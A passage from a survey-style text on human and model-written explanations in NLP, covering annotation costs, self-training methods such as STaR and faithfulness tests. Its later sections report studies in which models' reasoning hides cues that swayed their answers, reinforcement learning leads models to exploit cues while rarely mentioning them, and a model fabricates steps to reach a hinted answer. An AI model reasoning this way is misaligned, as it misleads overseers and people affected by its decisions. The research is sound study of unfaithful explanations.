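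The test set also had only 200 reviews, so the difference between 89.2% and 88.5% is one or two reviews, although the team averaged over nine overlapping training sets. One member of the team made all the highlights, presumably with more care than a typical crowdworker would take. The experiment does show fairly clearly that extra labels were helping less and less while highlights still helped, which is a good reason to add highlights to a dataset that already has plenty of labels.

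The classifier in that experiment knew nothing about language before training. Joshi and colleagues tested highlights on a pre-trained network, which needs much less help to learn that "tedious" is a bad word in a film review. They added a second term to the training loss:

loss = label loss + λ × (difference between the model's attribution scores and the human highlights).

The setting λ controls how strongly the network has to rely on the words that people highlighted. Using highlights for the entire training set didn't improve accuracy on new sentences of the same kind (94.1%, compared with 94.2% without highlights). It did improve accuracy on other kinds of review, from 90.7% to 92.0% on Amazon products, from 92.1% to 94.6% on Yelp and from 89.8% to 95.5% on a separate set of film reviews. The last gain is the least certain, because the results without highlights varied by nearly seven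 points. Highlights apparently help such a network mainly on text unlike its training data.

Joshi and colleagues then compared labelling with highlighting for equal amounts of annotation time. They started with 1,000 labelled sentences and used their timings to calculate how many new sentences people could label, or how many of the existing ones they could add highlights to, in a given time. In half an hour, people could label 13 sentences or highlight 16. The table shows how often the resulting models were right about both a film review and every version of it that someone had edited to change its meaning.

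| Extra annotation time | New labels | Highlights on existing sentences | New sentences with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| 30 minutes | 68.7% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| 5 hours | 71.6% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| 24 hours | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| 48 hours | 77.1% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

Joshi and colleagues report that 30 minutes of highlighting did about as well on average as 24 hours of labelling when models were tested on datasets they hadn't seen in training. They recommend collecting highlights when the budget is small, and either labels or both when it is large.

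The advice for small budgets rests on weak evidence. Adding 13 labels to 1,000 could hardly have made the model three points worse, and many of the figures have a margin of error of five points or more, so the early falls in the table are probably chance. The problem with the advice for large budgets is that the researchers may have run out of sentences to highlight. By these timings, people could highlight more than 1,500 sentences in 48 hours, but the starting set contained only 1,000. The results for highlights after 24 and 48 hours are also identical to the last digit. We therefore can't tell from the table whether highlights stop helping after a day's work.

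The same trade-off exists for images. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) estimates that marking the important region of an image costs 3.6 cents, three times as much as a label, and reduces the number of training images needed by a factor of three to ten. It concludes that collecting both is cheaper than collecting more labels. This is true for a tenfold reduction. But if the 3.6 cents is in addition to the 1.2 cents for the label, each image costs four times as much, and a threefold reduction would leave the total cost a third higher.

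Explanations can also save money by making the labels more accurate. McDonnell and colleagues found that individual workers judged pages correctly 80% of the time when they had to supply an excerpt and 65% of the time when they didn't, even though nobody used the excerpts. Having to justify an answer may have made workers think harder or deterred those who were clicking at random. With excerpts, a majority vote of three workers was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 86% for five workers without excerpts. At $0.05 per judgement, the three votes cost 15 cents and the five cost 25 cents. Drapeau's experiment found the opposite, probably because writing a justification takes much longer than copying an excerpt.

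Labels have become easier to get without human annotators. In Hartmann's pronoun study, the best language model was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators, and it beat all but one of the individual annotators. Where a model can label this well, projects have less reason to use annotators' time on labels, and the old exchange rate of 2 or 2.5 labels per explanation is no longer very useful.

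The comparison applies only to projects that use explanations to improve accuracy. If the goal is to train a model to write explanations, extra labels can't replace human examples, however cheap the labels are, because a label contains no reason for the model to imitate. The only large saving then comes from needing fewer examples.

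## Getting by with fewer human explanations

Camburu and colleagues trained their 2018 models on about 549,000 explanations. Two years later, Narang and colleagues taught a model to explain the same kind of example using 100. At the rates assumed for e-SNLI, the two sets would cost about $270,000 and $49. Other researchers have since used even fewer, but every method that needs fewer explanations relies more on something else, such as labels, a larger model or an answer key.

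### A hundred explanations and half a million labels

The T5 model that Narang and colleagues built can learn from a dataset in which few examples have an explanation. To find out how few it needs, they removed most of the explanations from each dataset, kept all the labels and trained the 11-billion-weight model again. On e-SNLI, accuracy hardly changed. BLEU fell gradually, but with 100 explanations it was still above 27.6, the best earlier score. On CoS-E, neither measure fell, and the researchers found the explanations about as good as those from the model trained on all the explanations.

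The CoS-E result is less impressive than it sounds, because crowdworkers accepted only 30% of the fully trained model's explanations, so there was little quality to lose. The e-SNLI result is more meaningful, but BLEU measures only overlap in wording with the reference explanations, and the model still had more than half a million human labels to learn from.

The model needed at least ten times as many human examples to learn to highlight as to learn to write explanations, although highlights are usually quicker for people to produce. Movie Reviews has 1,600 training reviews, and the model's highlights were reasonable when 1,000 of them had human highlights but almost worthless with 100. On MultiRC it needed about 10,000 highlighted examples, and with fewer its highlights had no overlap with the human ones. Narang and colleagues suggest that marking many passages takes more training than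 writing one sentence. The scoring may also have contributed, since a passage counted only if the model copied it exactly from the input.

Another way to need fewer human explanations is to reuse those from a similar dataset. Narang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of e-SNLI, which has explanations, and MultiNLI, which has only labels. Crowdworkers accepted 82% of the explanations the model then wrote for MultiNLI. The figure for Camburu and colleagues' 2018 network was about 2%, though the two teams judged explanations differently. Using highlights from Movie Reviews to help a model explain a larger set of IMDb reviews worked even better, at 94%. But the raters saw one highlighted passage at a time, so they couldn't notice evidence that the model had failed to highlight.

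Borrowing explanations from a different task was less reliable. To transfer from e-SNLI to CommonsenseQA, the researchers had to make the two formats similar by labeling each question a "premise" and adding a list of answer choices to the e-SNLI pairs. The model then produced explanations for most of the questions. In one of four examples the researchers selected, the model was asked where one can obtain a bass fiddle. It answered "music store" and explained that a bass fiddle is an instrument.

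Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, used between 70 and 203 human explanations per dataset and let the labels guide the rest. Their tasks were to identify how two things named in a sentence are related, and to judge customers' opinions of restaurants and laptops. They treated each missing explanation e as a latent variable, something nobody observed but which would help account for the label y of a text x. Training pushes up the right-hand side of

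log p(y | x) ≥ E_q [ log p(y | x, e) + log p(e | x) − log q(e | x, y) ].

Here q is a network that writes an explanation from the text and its label, E_q is the average over the explanations it might write, and p(y | x, e) is a second network that predicts the label from the text and an explanation. The method alternates between adjusting q towards explanations that make the known label more probable and retraining p on those explanations.

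With 75 human-written explanations and 2,830 labelled restaurant examples, this method reached an F1 score of 0.778, compared with 0.754 for a network trained on labels alone. Five graduate students also rated its explanations as more correct than those from a model trained only on the human-written ones (4.20 against 3.94 out of 5). Many of its explanations are simple statements about wording that a reader can check. Some are wrong, such as one that explains a label by the phrase "was removed into" when the sentence contains "was removed from".

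The system looks up explanations written for similar sentences and uses them to pick a label. It then writes a new explanation to fit that label and shows it to the user. Zhou and colleagues warn that this new explanation may not reflect how the model made its prediction.

### Forty-eight examples

Few-shot learning cuts the number of labels as well. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) created a benchmark called FEB, which gives a model only 48 examples with labels and explanations. The examples come from e-SNLI, ECQA, ComVE and SBIC, a collection of online posts labelled as offensive or not. They left out CoS-E because it was too noisy. Results from so few examples depend heavily on which ones the model gets, so they repeated everything with 60 random selections.

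They trained versions of T5 on the 48 examples. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by putting as many examples as would fit (28 to 45) into its prompt, without changing any weights. The input format mattered a lot. For a small version of T5, labeling the two e-SNLI sentences "premise" and "hypothesis" raised accuracy from 41% to 75%.

Three crowdworkers then judged whether each explanation justified the answer. "Yes" scored 100, "weak yes" 67, "weak no" 33 and "no" 0.

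| Dataset | Accuracy, T5 (3 billion weights) | Accuracy, GPT-3 | Plausibility, T5 | Plausibility, GPT-3 | Plausibility, human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 87.4% | 65.4% | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 65.9% | 60.6% | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 89.0% | 74.0% | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 71.7% | 74.2% | 64.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 78.5% | 68.6% | 43.4 | 50.6 | 76.3 |

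GPT-3 was usually worse at choosing the answer but better at explaining it. Its average explanation score of about 51 is probably too high, because the raters saw explanations only for answers the model had got right, and GPT-3 got a third of the e-SNLI pairs wrong. In SBIC, every inoffensive post has the same explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive", which a model can memorize. On the offensive posts, GPT-3 scored 52.6 and people scored 64.9.

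Entailment was the hardest e-SNLI label to explain, as it had been for the original annotators. GPT-3's explanations scored 27.1 on it, and even the human explanations scored only 63.5. The raters also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement about GPT-3's ECQA explanations was 0.12, where 0 is chance, so GPT-3's score on ECQA is especially unreliable.

### Training on a model's own output

In self-training, a model that has learned from a few human examples labels a large amount of new text, and another model trains on the result. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, extended this to explanations. They used 100 human examples per label or answer choice, which came to 300 for e-SNLI, 200 for ComVE and 500 for ECQA, and treated the rest of each training set as unlabelled text. Their method has three stages:

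1. A predictor learns to choose the label from the human examples. It labels all the other texts, a student model trains on those labels, and the student becomes the next teacher. The cycle repeats until the results stop improving.
2. An explainer learns to write an explanation from a text and its label. It goes through the same cycle, using the labels that the predictor supplied.
3. A final model trains on the output of both teachers and on the human examples, and learns to write the label and explanation together.

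Outputs that a teacher was unsure of count for less, which limits how far its mistakes spread. The researchers also wanted to stop the explainer from writing the same thing whatever label it received, so they changed its loss to

loss = explanation loss − λ × H(e | x).

H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the explainer spreads probability over the possible next words. The program calculates it with the label hidden. Because high entropy lowers the loss, the explainer learns to spread probability widely unless it has the label.

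| Training | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI BLEU | ComVE accuracy | ComVE BLEU | ECQA accuracy | ECQA BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human examples | 90.4% | 33.8 | 86.2% | 14.5 | 53.6% | 16.3 |
| Few examples only | 82.6% | 24.2 | 73.8% | 12.7 | 34.3% | 9.8 |
| Few examples, ordinary self-training | 83.4% | 25.2 | 78.8% | 10.4 | 41.8% | 9.7 |
| Few examples, two teachers | 84.0% | 30.2 | 79.6% | 14.8 | 44.3% | 17.1 |

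Ordinary self-training made the labels more accurate but barely improved the explanations. With two teachers, the explanations on ComVE and ECQA shared about as much wording with human ones as a fully trained model's did, but accuracy was still much lower.

The e-SNLI results overstate how well the method works, because T5 had already been trained on labelled NLI pairs from MultiNLI. With only 10 examples per label, it still got 82% right on e-SNLI, but it did no better than chance on ComVE. The team also used the full validation sets to decide when to stop training. For e-SNLI, that meant another 9,842 pairs with human labels and explanations, so the experiment relied on more than the 300 training examples.

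The entropy term worked as intended. On average, a joint model trained by ordinary self-training wrote a different explanation for every possible label in 73% of cases. The two-teacher model did so in 78% without the entropy term and 89% with it. This shows only that the explanation depends on the label, though Veerubhotla and colleagues present it as progress on faithfulness. A hiring model could pass this test by writing one convincing paragraph for accepting the nurse and another for rejecting her, even if neither included its actual reason for rejecting her.

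Removing bad explanations before they go into the training data also improves self-training. *ZARA* (Chen, Yen and colleagues, 2023) does this with existing NLI models. In ComVE, for example, a model might pick "I drove my computer to the gas station" as the nonsensical sentence because "you can't drive a computer". A good reason should contradict the sentence, and an NLI model can estimate the probability that it does. *ZARA* adds the highest-scoring answers and explanations to the 48 human examples and trains the model again, without any more human labels.

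On FEB, this raised the 3-billion-weight model's accuracy by two to five points on each dataset, although the smallest model's accuracy fell by two points on ECQA. The method's weakness is that the NLI model that scores the explanations may rely on telltale words instead of meaning. Chen and colleagues suspect this is why people's ratings varied so much for the e-SNLI explanations that the NLI model scored highest.

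### Keeping the reasons that reach the right answer

If people have already supplied the answers, a program can use them to filter the reasons. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, began with 10 CommonsenseQA questions that had written reasons and 9,741 that had only answers. Their model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-J gets the ten examples as a guide and writes a reason and then an answer for every training question.
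2. A program keeps the reasons that ended in the correct answer and discards the others.
3. For each question GPT-J got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and GPT-J writes a reason leading to it. The program removes the hint before saving the result.
4. The original GPT-J trains on everything that was kept, and this new version does the next round.

Given only the examples, GPT-J answered 36.6% of the validation questions correctly. Training it on the answers alone raised the score to 60.0%. STaR raised the score to 72.5%, or 68.8% without the hints. A version of GPT-3 thirty times the size of GPT-J, trained on answers alone, got 73.0%. On school mathematics problems, the gain was much smaller in absolute terms, from 5.8% to 10.7%.

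The filter in step 2 checks only the answer, so a bad reason survives whenever the answer happens to be right. Suppose a model reasons soundly about g questions and always gets them right, and guesses on another b questions with k choices each. The proportion of bad reasons among those it keeps is

(b/k) / (g + b/k).

With 500 of each and five choices, as in CommonsenseQA, the program keeps 500 good reasons and 100 bad ones, so one in six is bad. The share rises to one in four with the three labels of NLI, and to one in three with two possible answers. A hospital that applied the method to accept-or-reject decisions would therefore get the highest share of bad reasons. Zelikman and colleagues also identify yes-or-no decisions as a problem, but offer no solution.

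Having the model make more varied attempts doesn't help, because it also produces more answers that are correct only by luck. When the team tried this on addition problems, the written working gradually turned into nonsense and the model stopped improving.

Bad reasons are accepted even more easily when the model is given a hint. For example, a model given the answer "have fun" to the hamburger question might write: "The answer must be something people do with friends. People have fun with friends. Therefore, the answer is have fun." Zelikman and colleagues found reasons of this form, in which the model asserts that the answer fits without explaining why. The program then removes the hint, so the text looks like reasoning that led to the answer, and the model learns to write that way.

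Crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to the human-written ones in CoS-E, on questions the model had answered correctly. Zelikman and colleagues don't think this shows that the model explains as well as people do. They attribute it to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people.

STaR also discards every failed attempt. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a later version, V-STaR, that pairs failed solutions with successful ones to train a second model as a checker. But if a solution counts as successful whenever its final answer is correct, the checker will learn to approve some bad reasons.

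### Explanations written by larger models

By 2021, the largest language models wrote well enough that people might not need to write explanation datasets at all. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a question, its correct answer and 8 to 24 example explanations. Crowdworkers then compared GPT-3's explanation with the dataset's, without needing to know which was which.

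At first the examples came from the datasets. The researchers then replaced them with 115 explanations they had carefully written themselves, and finally they added a filter. The table gives the percentage of judgements that favoured GPT-3, then the percentage that favoured the human explanation. The rest were ties.

| Dataset | Dataset's own examples | Researchers' examples | Researchers' examples and filter |
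|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 45 to 20 | 79 to 7 | 94 to 3 |
| ECQA | 34 to 53 | 46 to 45 | 70 to 20 |
| e-SNLI | 25 to 64 | 41 to 50 | 43 to 50 |

Better examples greatly improved GPT-3's explanations. When the examples came from CoS-E, GPT-3 even reproduced a misspelled line about rivers and valleys that someone had pasted into the dataset hundreds of times. On e-SNLI, human-written explanations remained better than GPT-3's throughout.

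To build the filter, the team had GPT-3 write five explanations for each example and asked crowdworkers whether each was acceptable. About 5,000 of these yes-or-no judgements were enough to train a smaller model to predict the crowdworkers' answers. Judging explanations is a much easier job to give people than writing them, because it should be quicker and researchers can take a majority vote. But the filter can only choose among the explanations GPT-3 produces, and for about half of the NLI pairs, none of the five satisfied all three raters.

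In these comparisons, the researchers gave GPT-3 the answers to explain. They found that it could explain answers it would not have chosen just as well as those it would have. Its explanations were therefore arguments for a given answer, which may be enough for a training dataset, but they were not evidence of how GPT-3 would have decided. Wiegreffe and her colleagues advised against using such explanations in real systems until researchers understood this better.

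More recent work has looked at how closely the models' explanations resemble people's. *LiTEx* reports that telling a model which kind of reasoning to use, such as an everyday fact or a logical conflict, made its NLI explanations more concise and more like human ones. Giving it highlighted words did not help. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) includes a five-point scale for human-likeness that treats wordiness and over-explaining as signs of a language model. However, resemblance is only worth aiming for if the human explanations are good, and most of those in CoS-E are useless.

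In distillation, a large model (the teacher) writes explanations for many examples, and a small model (the student) trains on them as it would have trained on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues mention several such systems from 2022 and 2023. One of them, by Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues, produced small models that outperformed larger ones with less training data. A hospital might like distillation because it could run the small model on its own computers and keep applications private. But the teacher has only replaced the human annotator, and the student will learn the teacher's mistakes.

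### Rewarding only the answer

For tasks with answers that a program can check, one stage of training can now be done without human-written explanations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. R1-Zero started as an ordinary pre-trained language model. It wrote 16 attempts at each question, each with reasoning followed by an answer. A program rewarded attempts for correct answers and for following this layout, but did not assess the content of the reasoning.

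Each attempt's reward r is then compared with the others for the same question:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right layout, and the 4 correct ones earn an extra point. Each correct attempt then gets A = 1.73, and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, whereas STaR trained only on correct attempts.

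R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also began to write longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the finished model, R1, more readable, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. This reward made the model perform slightly worse, so the reasoning that worked best for the model was evidently not quite the easiest for people to follow. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes a further stage with about 800,000 samples, which combined the best of the model's own attempts with material on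 other subjects. DeepSeek also distilled its results into smaller models, which then reasoned better than before.

Like STaR's filter, the reward can accept faulty reasoning that ends in the correct answer. This is less of a problem in competition mathematics, where a guessed number is rarely right, but it can still happen. R1-Zero had also learned from a vast amount of human writing before this stage, so it did not learn to reason without human help.

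Other developers have since trained reasoning models with this kind of reward, but the approach is hard to apply to the nurse's case because a hospital can check the model's answers only against its recruiters' past decisions. A model rewarded for matching those decisions would learn any bias in them, along with a style of reasoning that tends to reach the same decisions.

### What people still have to supply

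Good examples still matter, but a few are enough. At ten minutes each, 48 explanations from recruiters paid $50 an hour would cost the hospital $400, compared with $16,700 for 2,000. The hospital should have its best recruiters write them, since a model given only 48 explanations may copy the faults in any of them.

Judging explanations can now cost more than writing them. The same recruiters would need 83 hours to give five thousand yes-or-no verdicts at a minute each, which would cost about $4,200. Crowdworkers can judge an explanation cheaply when the sentence is about a stick, but not when it is about licensing rules. Models' explanations also need the most checking in specialist fields, as the programmers who reviewed explanations of code errors found. And a model has no access to the hospital's unwritten criteria unless somebody supplies them.

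Researchers also need people to write explanations for test sets. GPT-3 fell short of the human score of 76 on FEB, and that score exists only because people wrote explanations for the same examples. If researchers replaced these with a model's explanations, other models could score well by sharing its tendencies and errors.

For everyday tasks, then, collecting human-written explanations is largely no longer a bottleneck. A short prompt is usually enough to get fluent explanations from a current model, without commissioning another half a million from people. Where only specialists can tell a good explanation from a bad one, their time is still scarce, but this now limits checking explanations more than writing them.

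An explanation can pass every filter these researchers used and still be false of the model. Suppose the hospital's model rejects the nurse because of her women's association, but its explanation cites the two-year gap in her employment. The explanation resembles what a recruiter would write, a rater would accept it, and it supports a decision that matches the hospital's records. It would pass because each filter compares the explanation with human writing, human opinion or the expected answer, not with what determined the decision.

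## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model

The model's explanation for rejecting the nurse may be unfaithful even if a recruiter would have given the same one, because the recruiter doesn't know what caused the model's prediction. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the gold explanations that annotators write for research datasets. A model may have relied on a different justification, or on a word that happens to predict the label but that no annotator would give as a reason.

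Making an explanation look more human can make it less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to label film reviews and e-SNLI pairs. They then asked each model to make the smallest edit that would change its own label, and to label the edited text afresh. If the label changed, the edit had altered something the model's decision depended on. When the prompt told the models to name the key evidence before editing, their edits fell more often on words that people had highlighted, but generally changed the label less often. Larger models did better on both measures, so agreement with people does carry some information about faithfulness, but choosing between these prompts by agreement alone would generally have favoured the less faithful one.

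Faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. In most of them, researchers change the input, see what happens to the model's answer, and check whether the explanation fits the result.

### Disturbing the answer and the explanation together

A self-rationalising model could learn to choose labels and write explanations as two unrelated skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for signs of this in the joint T5 model they had compared with a strict explain-then-predict system.

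The researchers first added random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the input words. If the label and the explanation depend on the same information, they should break down at about the same level of noise. The researchers scored the explanations automatically by measuring how much the explanations raised another network's accuracy. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, the labels deteriorated fastest as the variance of the noise rose from 15 to 20, and the explanations reached their lowest score at 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" at 15 and gave a sensible explanation. At 20 it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

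In a second test, they used gradients to find the words that mattered most to the label, hid those words and retrained the model. This made its explanations worse than hiding the same number of random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most to the explanation also made the labels less accurate. Both tests gave similar results on e-SNLI and the two versions of CoS-E.

Wiegreffe and colleagues call these links necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test is especially easy to pass, because noise strong enough to stop a model from writing a coherent sentence would probably ruin two unrelated skills at once. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) points out that a model also does well whenever its explanation changes with its label, whether or not the original explanation was faithful. The hospital's model could pass by writing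 one stock paragraph about employment gaps for every rejection and another about experience for every acceptance, because anything that changed the decision would also change the paragraph.

### Inserting a word

A stricter test checks whether the explanation mentions a reason that the researchers introduced. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models on human explanations, then inserted words into the test inputs until the answer changed. The inserted words contributed to the new answer, so the new explanation should mention them.

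In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered neutral and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit" in the hypothesis, the model changed its answer to contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person," is false and doesn't mention the colour.

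A second network, trained to fill in missing words, generated insertions that might change the answer. The researchers also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The table gives the range across the four designs of self-rationalising model they tested.

| Dataset | Inputs where some insertion changed the answer | Of these, inputs where an explanation left out the inserted words | The same failures as a share of all inputs |
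|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The researchers tried up to 32 insertions on each input and counted a failure if even one produced a bad explanation, so the result doesn't mean that a third to a half of the models' everyday explanations were unfaithful. The number of failures found also depends on how thorough the search was. Inserting "blue" might change the answer by making the model weigh the other words differently, in which case the colour isn't quite the reason. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare, and think the explanation should mention the word anyway.

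None of the four designs was consistently more faithful than the others. In some, the model generated the explanation without being given the label, and in others it started from the label, so the order of the steps mattered less than Camburu and colleagues had hoped in 2018.

The same researchers also tested whether a model gives the same answer when it receives only the reasons in its explanation, as it should if those reasons led to the original answer. For a neutral pair about people outside a building, one model generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this into a new pair, with "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. The model now predicted entailment, which contradicts its explanation. They found such contradictions for 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI test pairs and 23%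 to 40% of the ComVE examples. But the method needs explanations with a predictable form. Fewer than half of the e-SNLI explanations fitted a template well enough for a program to build a new pair, and the researchers found no way to do it for CoS-E.

### Counting needless mentions as well

A model can get a perfect score on the insertion test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because the explanation then includes every word that mattered. Siegel and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. The largest version left out the influential word in 24% of cases on ECQA and 29% on e-SNLI, so its explanations looked slightly more faithful on ECQA. But its explanations there copied so much of the question that they included unimportant words nearly as often as important ones. The correlation between a word's effect on the model's probabilities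 and whether the explanation included it was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* simplifies this correlation into a score called Phi-CCT, which needs only the model's text, not its probabilities. For each insertion, the tester records whether it changed the answer and whether the new explanation mentions it. Phi-CCT is the correlation between the two.

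Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions, and 20 of them change the answer. The explanations mention 15 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Didn't change the answer | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the difference between the products of the diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

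Phi-CCT = (15 × 40 − 5 × 40) / √(20 × 80 × 55 × 45) = 400 / 1,990 ≈ 0.20.

The score is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the words that changed the answer, and 0 if a mention carries no information about whether a word changed it. This model would do quite well on the original test, because its explanations mention 75% of the words that changed the answer. The correlation is low because they also mention half of the words that didn't. A word that appears in an explanation has a 27% chance of having changed the answer (15 of 55), compared with 11% for a word that doesn't appear (5 of 45).

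The score also depends on how often insertions change the answer, which has nothing to do with the explanations. If only 2% of insertions changed the answer and the model mentioned words at the same rates as before, its score would fall from 0.20 to 0.07. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions actually changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger models in the study. *Verbosity Tradeoffs* therefore proposes a second measure, F-AUROC, which compares the two mention rates directly and runs from 0.5 to 1. It uses explanations of several lengths, so that a model isn't penalized just for being brief or thorough. With a single length, the model in the example would get (1 + 0.75 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.625, however rare influential words were.

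The researchers tested 75 models, with 20,000 insertions for each dataset. Within each family, larger models were more faithful by every measure, but even large models sometimes left important factors out of their explanations. In one pair, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B predicted "neutral" with near certainty. When the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", it gave entailment a probability of 94%, and its explanation said that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, without mentioning the building's colour.

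These tests insert only single adjectives and adverbs, and check only whether the explanation contains the inserted word. They would fail an explanation that used a synonym and pass a nonsensical one that contained the word.

The method suits the nurse's case unusually well, because the hospital can test a specific word instead of random ones. It can run her application with and without "women's" before "professional association". If the decision changes and the explanation mentions only her two years at home, the explanation is unfaithful, and the hospital has found its bias. *Verbosity Tradeoffs* describes other researchers' work with such paired inputs for hiring, loans and university admissions. Across eight leading models, these researchers found influences that the explanations didn't mention, including gender, race, religion and the formality of an applicant's writing. As with other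 counterfactuals, someone has to think of the right change first.

### Planting a cue

A random word rarely changes a capable model's answer, so researchers have also planted cues meant to sway it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the next question, even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' chain-of-thought never mentioned the pattern and contained reasons for whichever answer they gave.

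Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do so before every answer, but they also often fail to mention what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and a visual pattern, and examined the cases where a cue changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the cue was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that the reasoning is faithful. When Chen's team used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit cues more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

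Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using the same six kinds of cue and 498 questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 was among the 12, so it must have scored higher than the 39% Chen's team reported. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

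Part of any difference between two such studies comes from how each one defines an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On cues that gave a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A figure of 25% or 39% is therefore less precise than it looks, and it is safest to compare models within a single study.

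Young also searched the thinking text and the final answer of each response separately for keywords. The cue was acknowledged in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. They may also just leave it out because a final answer is shorter, and a keyword search can't show which explanation is right. Either way, if the hospital sends the nurse only the final answer, she is less likely to see the cue acknowledged.

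### Whether a hidden cue makes the reasoning false

Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that the tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. For example, a user's suggestion of option C might lead the model to look at C more closely and find a sound argument for it. That argument may then determine the answer, in which case the written reasoning would be accurate, though it omits the suggestion.

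This is partly a dispute about definitions. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every causally important factor, so they would include the user's suggestion. The accountability argument supports their view. If a recruiter had written "not sure about this one" in the file and the model then gave a respectable reason for rejecting the nurse, she would need to know about the note.

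In at least one case, researchers have looked inside a model and found that it worked backwards from an answer it had been given. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how a model completed the sentence about Dallas, also gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that reached 4 by way of the value 0.8. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the trace showed that the model had started from the hint and made up the 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

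Models can also give unfaithful explanations when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary test questions and looks for inconsistencies, such as a model using different lines of reasoning to give the same answer to two contradictory questions. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. Barez and colleagues describe related cases in which a model makes a mistake partway through and then continues as if it hadn't. For example, it might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then add the correct length, 13, without mentioning the correction. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have done some of the computation outside them.

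Other tests change the model's reasoning instead of the question. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. Young reports that the effect varied a good deal between tasks. Siegel and colleagues note that this measures whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text describes the decision accurately. The answer may depend closely on the written reasoning even if that reasoning leaves out something that influenced it.

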